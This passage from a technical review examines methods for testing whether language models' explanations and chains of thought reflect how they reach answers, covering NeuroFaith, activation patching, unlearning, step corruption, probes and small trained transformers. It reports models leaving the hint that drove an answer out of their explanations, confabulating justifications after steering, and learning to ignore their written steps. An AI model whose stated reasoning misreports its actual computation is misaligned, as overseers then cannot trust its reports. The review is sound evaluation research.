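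The measure is the logarithm of a ratio of ratios. Suppose that among faithful explanations, the added fact leads to a correct answer for 60% of those that named the wrong director and 30% of those that named the right one, a ratio of 2. Among unfaithful explanations, the figures are 50% and 40%, a ratio of 1.25. The measure is then ln(2/1.25), or 0.47, and a positive value favours NeuroFaith. The other tests either supplied the second step or changed the second relation in a question the model had answered correctly, for example by asking about the director's father instead of the director's country.

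On the full dataset, eight of the nine results for the Gemma models were positive, which is useful evidence because these tests don't use Patchscopes. But the comparison with other measures is less favourable than Bhan and colleagues suggest. On a subset of 352 questions, they report that NeuroFaith did better on average than both a counterfactual test and attribution agreement, which compares what the answer and the explanation depend on. NeuroFaith clearly beat the counterfactual test. However, they ran attribution agreement only on the two smaller models because it takes so much computation, and on those models it averaged 0.07 while NeuroFaith averaged 0.03.

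### Erasing a concept

In classification, an explanation can cite several concepts, and researchers change the hidden states to test whether each one affects the classification. Bhan and colleagues used two datasets of 4,000 texts: AG News, which contains articles in categories such as "sport" and "business", and Ledgar, which contains contract clauses. Both came with labelled concepts, such as "athletic competitions" or "notice periods". For each concept, the researchers found a direction, c, in the hidden states that distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. They used only concepts they could detect reasonably well.

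They then subtracted the direction in steps, replacing each chosen hidden state h with h − λc as λ rose from 0 to 1, and fitted a straight line to the probability of the model's original answer:

p = β₀ + β₁λ

The slope β₁ is the concept's importance, and the explanation's score is the share of its concepts with an importance above zero. The formula as written has the wrong sign. If removing "athletic competitions" lowers the probability of "sport" from 0.9 to 0.5, the slope is about −0.4. The formula would therefore reject this concept even though it supports the answer, and would accept a concept whose removal makes the answer more likely.

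This may be only a notation error. Bhan and colleagues also describe a gradient-based importance score, which is positive when adding the concept raises the probability. For small changes, that score has the opposite sign to β₁. In their example of an article classified as sport, "sport event" and "athletic competition" both pass, as expected if the code reverses the sign. Anyone reusing the method should count a concept when β₁ is below zero.

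Even with the sign corrected, the edit only approximates erasure because it subtracts the same vector from every hidden state, however much of the concept that state contains. It can therefore remove too little or push the state past zero. The researchers test whether the slope differs from zero, but subtracting an unrelated vector might also make the model less sure of its answer.

The score also does not account for omissions. One explanation of a contract clause cited post-termination obligations, the duration of surviving terms and the survival of payment obligations. Two of these had an effect, so the explanation scored 2/3. It would have scored the same if the model had relied mainly on a fourth concept that the explanation left out. An explanation that cites one minor influence and omits the decisive one scores 1. The score could therefore miss the main problem in the hint tests, which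 was that explanations left out the professor. The correlation that Matton and colleagues use is better here because it falls when a concept has a large effect and explanations rarely cite it.

In classification, faithfulness did not rise steadily with the size of the Gemma models. As a different kind of support for the measure, Bhan and colleagues note that it marks counterintuitive explanations as unfaithful, such as one that cites "companies" as a reason for classing an article as world news. But calling an explanation counterintuitive is a judgment about its plausibility, and a model might really use mentions of companies in that way.

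### Steering towards faithful explanations

In 2024, Tanneru and colleagues tried several ways to make chains of thought more faithful, including editing activations, which had minimal success. Bhan and colleagues also tried editing activations, but for explanations written after the answer. They first trained linear probes to predict from the hidden states whether NeuroFaith would classify an explanation as faithful. The probes reached F1 scores of 61.1–74.5%, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected.

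F1 depends on how common each class is. If 60% of explanations are faithful, a probe that labels every explanation "faithful" gets an F1 of 75% for that class. With classes of equal size and F1 averaged over both, random guessing gets about 50%.

The probes also transferred poorly between tasks, which suggests that they didn't detect one general property. For Gemma-2-27B, a probe trained on two-hop questions scored 61.3% on news articles but 36.1% on contracts. A probe trained on news articles did better on contracts, scoring 63.1%. For the smaller models, every such transfer scored between 40% and 56%. A probe for two-hop questions might just detect how well known the people in the question are.

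Adding the faithfulness direction to the hidden states repaired about 8–11% of unfaithful explanations of two-hop answers. For Gemma-2-27B's correct answers, this would raise the share of faithful explanations from 68.8% to about 72%, if steering made no faithful explanations unfaithful. A direction for reducing hallucination worked about as well overall, and one for reducing deception worked less well.

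Steering's success rate depended heavily on the kind of failure. Steering worked best when the answer was correct and the right entity was decodable but the explanation didn't name it, repairing 40–58% of these cases across the three Gemma models. In the Chomsky example, the steered explanation named Noam Chomsky instead of Morris Halle. For explainer parrots, the success rate was only 1–2%. Even these few successes are puzzling, because the explanation already named the right entity and the descriptions did not. Changing the explanation's wording couldn't fix that, so either steering also changed the decoded states or the extraction and matching steps were noisy.

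The larger problem is that NeuroFaith provided both the labels used to find the steering direction and the scores used to judge the result. Steering may have made the explanations name whatever Patchscopes can decode, which would be an improvement only if the model used the decoded entity. Bhan and colleagues could have checked this more independently by repeating their behavioural tests on the steered explanations.

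### Whether answer and explanation use the same components

Attribution agreement avoids interpreting the hidden states. The idea is that if an explanation describes the computation behind an answer, the model should depend on the same parts of the input, and perhaps of the network, when it produces the answer and when it produces the explanation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) measures this agreement with activation patching.

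To measure a hidden state's effect, researchers first run the model on the original question (the clean run), then on a version with words replaced so that the correct answer changes (the corrupted run). They then repeat the corrupted run many times, each time restoring one hidden state from the clean run. Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after one state is restored. That state's effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

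Doing this for every token position and layer gives a table of effects on the answer. A second table gives the effects on the explanation, averaged over its tokens. The faithfulness score, CaF, is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which compares the patterns of effects and ignores their overall size. For example, the effects (0.6, 0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0) have a similarity of 1, while (0.6, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.3) have a similarity of 0.1.

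An earlier method, CC-SHAP, compares answer and explanation in a similar way but uses SHAP attributions for the input alone. SHAP evaluates the model on many partial inputs that it would rarely receive in practice. In a task where Gemma-2-2B had to spot an illogical statement, Yeo and colleagues replaced that statement with a sensible one and checked which words received the higher scores. The changed words scored higher in only 12% of cases with SHAP and in nearly 95% with patching. But the comparison favours patching, because the two runs differ only at the changed words, so restoring an unchanged word at the input has no effect.

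The 2024 preprint reports results for the basic and chat versions of three Gemma-2 models, averaged over three random seeds, with 100 questions per task. The counterfactual test inserts a word into the question and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted word. These are the scores on common-sense questions, multiplied by 100.

| Gemma-2 model | CaF | CC-SHAP | Counterfactual test |
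|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 13 | 62 | 14 |
| 2B chat | 25 | 74 | 57 |
| 9B | 18 | 35 | 20 |
| 9B chat | 39 | 89 | 57 |
| 27B | 34 | 40 | 20 |
| 27B chat | 37 | 15 | 59 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat models give more faithful explanations than basic models. The CaF scores support this, though the difference is small at 27B. But the basic models' prompts included three worked examples and the chat models' prompts included none, so training wasn't the only difference between them. The largest chat model's rank also varies by measure. It comes first on the counterfactual test, second on CaF and last on CC-SHAP.

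The score was higher when Yeo and colleagues compared only token positions than when they compared only layers, for example 49 against 35 for the 9B chat model. Answers and explanations therefore seem to depend on the same words more than on the same layers. We would expect this even if the explanation were invented, because it would still have to discuss the words in the question.

CaF doesn't check the content of an explanation. A model could use the hidden state at *Persona* to produce both "Sweden" and a false claim about how it got there, and the two tables could still match closely. A score of 39 would be easier to interpret alongside the score for an explanation of a different answer to the same question. If that score were 35, most of the agreement would have nothing to do with the stated reasons. NeuroFaith does check the content, but its two-hop version doesn't test whether the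 answer depends on it.

### A control for each kind of evidence

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) is about the controls missing from these studies. Its question is whether a model explaining its answer reuses the cause of that answer or makes up a story from the answer alone. An explanation that omits the cause doesn't settle this, because the model could use the cause while writing the explanation and still not name it.

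Eftekharizadeh added a hint to multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so that the cause of a model's answer would be known. The hint was a sentence attributing a wrong answer to "a domain expert". Across 2,116 questions, it raised the rate of choosing that answer by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65 in Qwen3-8B and 64 in Llama-3.2-3B. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 1.8%, 6.4% and 0.4% of cases, respectively. Each internal test compared a hint naming one wrong option, X, with a hint naming another, X′. In both conditions, the prompt asked the model why it chose X.

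Evidence that a model uses a particular variable has to exceed what the same procedure produces when the variable's identity is removed:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

The control depends on the kind of evidence:

- **A few components carry most of the effect.** These components may matter for writing any text, so the control is a random set from the same layers and of the same kinds.
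- **Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation.** Any foreign activations might do that, so the control copies them from a run with a different hint.
- **A direction in the hidden states reveals the hint.** The model may not use this information, so one control is a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels. Another is a random direction that matches the typical spread of the hidden states.

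Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules before looking at the final test questions and chose the layer by how well it revealed the hint rather than by where an intervention worked.

The first two kinds of evidence failed during development on Qwen3-1.7B. In the explanation run, the most important components recovered 2.42 times as much of the hint's effect as random ones on one set of questions, but only 1.85 times as much on another, below the required 2. Copying activations from a run with the original hint moved the probabilities for the explanation's first word by 0.194, compared with 0.189 for activations from a run with the other hint. After a correction for misaligned tokens, the difference between the two hints was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

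The third test modelled the hidden state at the end of the question as the sum of a part due to the question and a part due to the option that the hint names. Subtracting the states for the two versions of a question cancelled the first part, and combining many such differences gave a direction for each pair of options. On new questions, these directions accounted for 94–97% of the variation between the two versions.

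Eftekharizadeh then either erased the component of the state along this direction or replaced it with its value under the other hint. The effect, Δ, is how far this moved the first-word probabilities towards those for X′, divided by how far changing the hint itself moved them. To pass, the effect had to differ reliably from zero, and the control had to reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The control's effect also had to lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

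| Model | Main result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Erasing: 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacing: 0.0001 | Detectable but negligible, and not specific |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Erasing: 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | Scrambled labels reproduce 61–76% of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Replacing: 0.0005 (0.0002 to 0.0008) | Passes, but with much larger edits than the controls |

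The Llama-3.2-3B results best illustrate why comparing with a random direction isn't enough. The effect was larger than that of the matched random direction with all three random seeds. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels made edits of about the same size and reproduced most of the effect, so most of it probably didn't depend on which option the hint named. Even this control isn't perfect, because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the fit combined.

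Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion when the component was replaced. But an audit found that the real edits were about three times as large as those with scrambled labels and twelve times as large as those along the random direction. Directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes, because a hidden state may extend further along one than another. The real direction may therefore have had more effect only because its edits were larger. Early results for this model would also have been misleading on their own. Erasing the direction had a positive effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design, but the estimate on the final test was −0.0006, which is indistinguishable from zero.

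The results from the two Llama models matter for NeuroFaith's reading version because they suggest that how easily a researcher can read something from a hidden state is a poor guide to how strongly it influences the model. The hint changed the answer less than half as often in the 1B model as in the 3B model, but it was almost as recoverable from the 1B model's hidden states (94.1%) as from the 3B model's (95.5%).

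These failures don't show that the hint has no effect on explanations. Measuring Δ requires that changing the hint in the prompt changes the first-word probabilities, so the failures concern particular routes inside the model. The third test edited one token position at an early layer, and the model could still read the hint from the prompt. A small effect is therefore unsurprising, and even the largest was 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint. With effects this small, requiring controls to stay within 0.1 is not a meaningful check, and every model passed it every time. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failure as "not established" for the route tested.

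The design also changes both the option named in the hint and whether the hint agrees with the answer. The model always explains option X, so a hint naming X agrees with the answer and a hint naming X′ contradicts it. An effect could therefore reflect the disagreement instead of the option. And where the model didn't originally follow the hint, it has to justify an answer it didn't choose.

The controls would be easy to add to NeuroFaith. In classification, researchers could subtract directions fitted to scrambled concept labels, keeping the edits the same size, and count a cited concept only if its own direction has a clearly larger effect. For steering, they could fit a direction to scrambled "faithful" and "unfaithful" labels and measure the share of explanations it repairs. If that share were close to 8–11%, the repairs would be weak evidence of a faithfulness direction.

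## Testing whether written reasoning steps drive the answer

The explanations that NeuroFaith scores come after the answer, so they can't have caused it. A chain of thought is written before the answer, which may depend on it. To test this, researchers change the text, the model's weights or its hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

Separating necessity, sufficiency and timing helps in interpreting the results. Suppose a model writes "Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona*, and he was Swedish" and then answers "Sweden". If a researcher deletes this sentence and the model still answers "Sweden", the sentence wasn't necessary. If the researcher instead changes "Swedish" to "Danish" and the model answers "Denmark", the sentence was sufficient to determine the answer. The same model can produce both results. Neither shows when the model arrived at "Sweden", which could have been before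 it wrote anything.

### Erasing a step from the weights

A researcher who deletes "Bergman directed *Persona*" from the text doesn't delete it from the model, which may still recall the fact from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to erase the knowledge itself. Their method, Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), works like this:

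1. The model writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. The researchers take one sentence and train the model to find its content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, less likely in that context.
3. The modified model answers the question directly, without written reasoning.
4. The researchers go back to the original model and repeat the process with the next sentence.

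If erasing any one sentence changes the answer, the whole chain counts as faithful.

The training has to make the sentence less likely without damaging the model. Let r be a word's new probability divided by its original one. The loss for that word is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, the loss falls from 1.39 when r is 1 to 0.19 when r is 0.1. It can't go below zero, so the further the word's probability drops, the less the loss can still fall. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on four sentences from other questions.

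Tutek and colleagues checked each edit in three ways. The erased sentences became 11–72% less likely, depending on the model and dataset. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, 95–99.5% of answers stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The table shows how often erasing a sentence changed the answer. The figures in brackets come from an older test, in which another language model adds a mistake to one reasoning step and the original model answers after reading the altered reasoning.

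| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6% (16.2%) | 64.4% (31.1%) | 40.0% (31.6%) | 39.1% (27.6%) |
| OpenbookQA | 44.3% (18.0%) | 68.6% (45.9%) | 60.0% (35.7%) | 46.2% (38.5%) |
| Sports | 29.3% (30.0%) | 64.9% (65.5%) | 45.3% (36.8%) | 54.0% (52.2%) |
| StrategyQA | 30.7% (32.3%) | 71.0% (48.3%) | 48.2% (30.2%) | 22.2% (49.7%) |
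| TruthfulQA | 68.5% (25.0%) | 85.7% (32.9%) | 44.4% (30.3%) | 29.1% (31.9%) |

Erasing knowledge changed more answers than adding mistakes in 15 of the 20 cases. Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests on the text may underestimate faithfulness.

The two tests measure different things. In FUR, the modified model answers without writing any reasoning, because new reasoning could itself change the answer. The researchers therefore use only questions that the original model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. This excludes every question on which reasoning changed the answer, where the text is most likely to matter. If erasing knowledge mentioned in the chain changes the answer, the model probably used that knowledge to answer directly, but the test can't show that writing it down had any effect.

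An answer can also change even if the model didn't rely on the erased step. If a step says "so the answer is Sweden", training against its content words may make the model less likely to choose Sweden. Side effects also matter because a chain passes if any one of its edits changes the answer. If each edit changes 4% of unrelated answers and a chain has five sentences, about 18% of unrelated answers would change at least once, assuming the changes are independent. The rates in the table don't subtract a baseline for this. Erasing sentences from an unrelated chain would provide one, similar to the matched controls that Eftekharizadeh used for hidden states.

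Tutek and colleagues also found that answers changed more often when the erasure was stronger, with a correlation of 0.889. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. However, stronger erasure also damages the model more, so it would probably change more answers even if the chains were unfaithful.

### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The erasure may have failed, or the chain may have been unfaithful. The model may also have more than one way to reach the answer. For example, it could have used the fact about Bergman to reach "Sweden" but also have stored the fact that the characters in *Persona* speak Swedish. After the researchers erase the fact about Bergman, the model can still infer "Sweden" from the language. The explanation was accurate, even though the model could reach the same answer without the fact it cited. Erasing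 both facts together might reveal this, but FUR erases one sentence at a time.

Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, which is reasonable if most of the changed answers are not side effects.

They also measured how much erasing each step lowered the probability of the original answer, and asked people how well the step supported that answer. Over 100 examples, the correlation between the two was only 0.15, so the steps people find convincing are a poor guide to the knowledge the model needs, at least as FUR measures it.

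### Corrupting a step in the text

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt the reasoning text without changing the model's weights. They take a correct chain, introduce an error at step k, such as "15 × 2 = 32", and delete everything after that step. They then measure how much the model's confidence in the correct answer drops, which is more sensitive than checking whether the answer changes.

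Confidence here is a margin between logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

LD = (logit of the correct answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

S is the typical spread of the model's logits. The score, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that the corruption removes:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 12, the next-highest answer has 6, and S is 2. The margin is 3. If the corrupted chain changes the logits to 9 and 7.5, the margin is 0.75 and the NLDD is 75%. If the margin had instead grown to 4.5, the NLDD would be −50%, meaning the corrupted chain made the model more confident in the correct answer. A score near zero means the corruption made little difference.

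S has no effect on the final score because it divides both margins and cancels. In the example, the score is 75% whether S is 1 or 10. Ye and colleagues introduce S to make different models comparable, but any comparability comes from dividing by the clean margin.

They tested three models on matching brackets, logic puzzles with invented categories ("every wumpus is a zumpus"), and school mathematics problems. The table gives the average NLDD and, in brackets, the step where corruption had the largest average effect.

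| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets (12 steps) | 3.0 (step 11) | 9.5 (step 11) | 12.5 (step 9) |
| Logic (16 steps) | 20.6 (step 16) | 84.3 (step 16) | −52.5 (step 11) |
| Mathematics (8 steps) | 96.7 (step 6) | 96.1 (step 5) | 61.5 (step 6) |

All three models depended heavily on their written reasoning in mathematics, but they differed sharply in logic. Gemma solved 99% of the logic puzzles, yet corrupting its written reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful" and conclude that Gemma had already worked out the answer, so its written reasoning only hindered it.

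Gemma's confidence may have risen because each corrupted chain leaves out the later steps, not because it contains an error. Comparing each corrupted chain with a correct chain cut off at the same point would separate these two effects. The kind of error may also matter, since changing "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus" could push a model towards answering "false", which is sometimes correct. Whatever the cause, a large negative score means that the text affects the model, though not in the way a reader would expect.

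### Where later steps stop mattering

Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon, k*, as the step with the largest average effect, excluding step 1. They report that it falls 70–85% of the way through the chain and that later steps contribute little or do harm. They suggest that developers could cut these steps.

The paper's own table of horizons shows a wider range, from 63% to 100% of the chain. For Llama and DeepSeek on logic, k* is the last step, so there are no later steps to cut. For Gemma on logic, k* is only the step where corruption raised confidence least. The average NLDD was −22.9 at that step and fell as low as −120.2 at later steps.

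A peak at step 6 shows that corrupting steps 7 and 8 has less effect, but those steps may still be useful. By step 7, the model already has six correct steps, which may be enough to reach the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the model didn't rely on the step or that the earlier steps were sufficient. To justify cutting the last steps, a researcher would have to remove them from a correct chain and check that the answer stays the same.

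The bracket task also shows that a probe can find information that the model fails to use to produce the right answer. A probe could read how many brackets were open from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, but Gemma solved none of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

If a model's answer is already set before it writes any reasoning, a probe might find that answer in its hidden states at that point. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion fits a set of clues.

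For each task, Cox and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They computed a direction by subtracting the average state before a "no" answer from the average state before a "yes" answer. On new questions, a state more closely aligned with this direction predicts "yes". They measured the accuracy of these predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

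They also tested the text itself by replacing the reasoning with three dots or with a similar chain that led to the wrong answer. Each of these tests used 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answer changed: reasoning removed | Answer changed: misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
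| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicted answers almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social norms, and least well on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This fits the idea that models compute answers to easy questions early and answers to harder ones as they write.

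The anachronism results also show that written reasoning can be unnecessary for a model's answer but sufficient to change it. Qwen 2.5 7B changed only 6% of its answers when Cox and colleagues removed its reasoning, but 78% when they replaced it with misleading reasoning.

The low figures for removal on logical deduction may understate how often a model needs its reasoning, because a model that has to guess between yes and no will repeat its original answer about half the time. Gemma 2 9B changed 20% of its answers, so it may have needed the reasoning for about 40% of the questions.

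A high AUC doesn't prove that the model has made a decision, either. If a sentence puts an iPhone in the Second World War, the hidden state may represent the clash before the model has connected it with "yes". Since the models are usually right, a probe that detects such clashes will also predict their answers. A better test would use only questions the model gets wrong, where its answer differs from the correct one. Cox and colleagues themselves think the probes detect general concepts such as implausibility rather than a stored answer.

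### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden states at one layer while the model wrote. As a control, they added random directions of the same length, at right angles to it. The probe's direction changed answers more often than the random ones for every model and task. The rate of changed answers rose with the strength of steering and varied between models. The random directions also changed many answers, and their rate levelled off at about 50%, as we would expect if the model had started guessing. The gap between the probe's direction and the random ones was widest for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random directions disturbed those models less.

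After being steered to a wrong answer, one model justified it by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, in which the conclusion follows from a false premise. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

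GPT-5-mini sorted these responses into categories. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 5 as sound. When it labelled the same responses again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. The most common result was incoherent reasoning, which became more common as the steering grew stronger. This weakens Cox and colleagues' argument that steering changes the answer while leaving the model's ability to reason intact, though the confabulated cases support it.

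The experiment can't establish when the model settled on its answer, because Cox and colleagues steered every token, including the answer, and may only have pushed the model towards "yes" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. A stricter test of timing would change the hidden states only before the reasoning begins and then keep the written text fixed. If the answer still changed, the early state must have affected it other than through the written text.

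These results may not apply to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, the AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with the random directions. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning.

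A model can choose its answer before writing out its reasoning and still be faithful, if the reasoning accurately reports how it chose. For this reason, Tutek and colleagues don't count reasoning as unfaithful just because the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

### Shared concepts that may not matter

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's hidden states when it answers directly with those when it reasons first. If the two answers depend on the same concepts, the written reasoning may reflect how the model reaches its direct answer.

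To identify concepts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. They ran five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on four sets of questions. At the point where the model was about to answer, they listed the features active in both runs. They then subtracted these shared features from the hidden state in the direct run and measured the effect:

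Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

If removing the shared features lowers the probability of "Sweden" from 0.8 to 0.3, Δp is 0.5.

The degree of overlap predicted this effect poorly. Wang and colleagues split the cases at the median for both overlap and Δp. About 54% of the cases with high overlap also had a high Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Measuring overlap alone would therefore give little information about which concepts the answer depended on.

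Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by a large amount on average. Removing the same number of features that were active in only one run did almost nothing, even when the researchers matched the size of the edit. Removing the strongest features from the direct run had only a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. Removing the shared features after written reasoning lowered the answer's probability by a similar amount.

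This is good evidence that the two answers rely on some of the same internal features, but weaker evidence about the written steps. Wang and colleagues used only questions where both runs gave the same answer, and compared hidden states at the moment of answering. We would expect some overlap between two states that are about to produce the same word. A useful comparison is a run in which three dots replace the reasoning. If the shared features mattered just as much there, the result wouldn't depend on what the model wrote. And the main test removes features from a run that contains no written reasoning, so it can't show that written reasoning affected the answer.

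The effect also varied by layer. On one set of logic questions, it peaked at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring layers could differ by 0.3. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the peak or the average across layers. The average is safer, because picking the best of dozens of layers will inflate the score unless the researcher picks the layer using separate questions.

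Some of the important shared features never appeared in the chain of thought. This resembles the omissions in hint tests.

### Why the results conflict

Gemma-2-9B's answers seem to depend on its written reasoning in one study but not in another. On Ye and colleagues' logic puzzles, corrupting the chain raised the model's confidence. On Cox and colleagues' logical deduction questions, written reasoning raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, the largest gain of any model and task they tested. Ye and colleagues attribute the differences between their three models' results to architecture, but the models also differ in size and training data. Task difficulty may explain more, since Gemma solved nearly all of the puzzles but did only moderately better than chance on the deduction questions without written reasoning.

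Gemma's results on sports are more puzzling. A probe on its hidden state before the reasoning predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.956, yet 52% of its answers changed when Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning. If the answers had already been fixed, most should have stayed the same. Perhaps the early hidden state contains facts that predict where the reasoning will lead, such as which sport an athlete plays, but Gemma can use these facts only after writing them down. If so, decoding an answer early doesn't show that the answer is already fixed.

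Tutek and colleagues' two tests can disagree for similar reasons, and a single faithfulness score would hide the disagreement. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B changed 68.5% of its answers after they erased a step from its weights, but only 25.0% after they added a mistake to the text. The model may need the knowledge in the step but rely more on its weights than on the written text. Phi-3-mini showed the opposite pattern on StrategyQA, changing 22.2% of its answers after erasure and 49.7% after an added mistake. It may have several ways of reaching each answer but still follow a wrong step when the text contains one.

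### How training can produce a shortcut

With a large language model, nobody knows in advance which computation the model uses. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on two million short arithmetic chains. Each chain has a prompt, e₁, one reasoning step, e₂, and an answer, e₃:

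a × b − c → d − c → o

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around from 96 to 0. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, because −1 wraps around to 96.

The researchers define faithfulness in two ways. The consistency definition requires the model's reasoning step and answer to both be correct for every prompt. Because this tests correctness, it would reject a model that made a mistake in e₂ and then based its answer on it, and it would accept a model that ignored e₂ as long as everything it wrote was right.

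The intervention definition avoids the second problem by changing e₂. Suppose the prompt is 2 × 9 − 19 and a researcher changes e₂ to 20 − 19. A model that reasons stepwise answers 1, because it uses only e₂. A model that takes the shortcut, called skip-step reasoning, answers 96, because it uses only e₁. To be perfectly faithful, the model must also write the correct e₂ in the first place. For a stepwise model, the written step is necessary and sufficient for the answer, which is rarely so clear in a language model.

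With error-free training data, either method would predict every answer, yet the models learned to reason stepwise. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since e₂ needs one operation and e₁ needs two. When they made the prompt harder by using three operations, the models kept using the written step at higher noise. When they swapped the order of e₁ and e₂, the models still relied on the simpler expression, so its position wasn't the reason.

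### Noise and the switch to the shortcut

The researchers then added noise to the training data. With probability ε₁, they replaced a or b in the prompt with a random number, and with probability ε₂, they did the same to d in the reasoning step. They kept the correct answer to the original problem. With more noise in the step, the prompt therefore predicts the answer better relative to the step.

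The models used the written step until ε₂ passed a threshold, and then quickly came to ignore it. The threshold was higher than ε₁, so they kept using the step even when the prompt was slightly more reliable.

With ε₁ = 1% and ε₂ = 10%, a single model first learned the format, then reasoned stepwise and got about 90% of answers right. Next, in a mixed phase, it compared the prompt with the step. If they agreed, it gave their shared answer; otherwise, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Finally, it switched to the shortcut and got about 99% right.

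Training pushes the model this way because each change lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that follows the step with suitable confidence has an average loss of about 0.78 nats. In the mixed phase, the loss is close to zero when the prompt and step agree and ln 97, or 4.57 nats, in the 11% of cases where they don't, so the average is 0.50. The shortcut lowers the average to about 0.10. The mixed phase therefore lowers the loss without improving accuracy, which fits the flat accuracy the researchers observed.

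They describe the mixed phase as implicit self-verification, because the hidden states distinguish chains that agree from chains that don't. That name is generous, since the model detects the conflict but does nothing to resolve it. With 10% noise in both places, the model was still in this phase when training ended. It would have done better to split its probability between the two candidate answers, because one of them is usually right. With ε₁ = 10% and ε₂ = 1%, the model stayed stepwise.

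The timing of the phases, and even which phase the model ended in, varied with the random seed. A five-layer model shifted to the shortcut much faster than the usual three-layer one, and its uncertainty never rose during the shift.

The researchers also report that the written steps affect the answer less when there is an obvious shortcut. In a version of the task modulo 38, the chain is (a ± b) × c → d × c → o, and they tested prompts where c is 0, 2 or 19 because the answer is then often 0. Changing d affected the answer less on these prompts. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so even a model that always computed its answer from d would give the same answer after the change. If the three values are equally common, such a model would keep its answer about 52% of the time on these prompts, compared with 8% over all prompts. The arithmetic therefore explains some of the apparent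 unfaithfulness.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong suggest that long training on written reasoning may make language models less faithful. Their experiments show how this could happen, but didn't include language models or reinforcement learning. The shortcut of computing the answer directly from the prompt was also easy to learn, because it took only two operations. A model that can't solve a problem without writing has no accurate shortcut to switch to, so noise in the written steps should be less likely to make it ignore them.

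## Translating activations into features and words

Nobody can list in advance the methods a large language model is likely to use, though Wang, Alazali and Zhong could do this for their small transformers. Researchers therefore try to turn the large model's activations into something readable, which they can compare with the model's own account.

### From neurons to features

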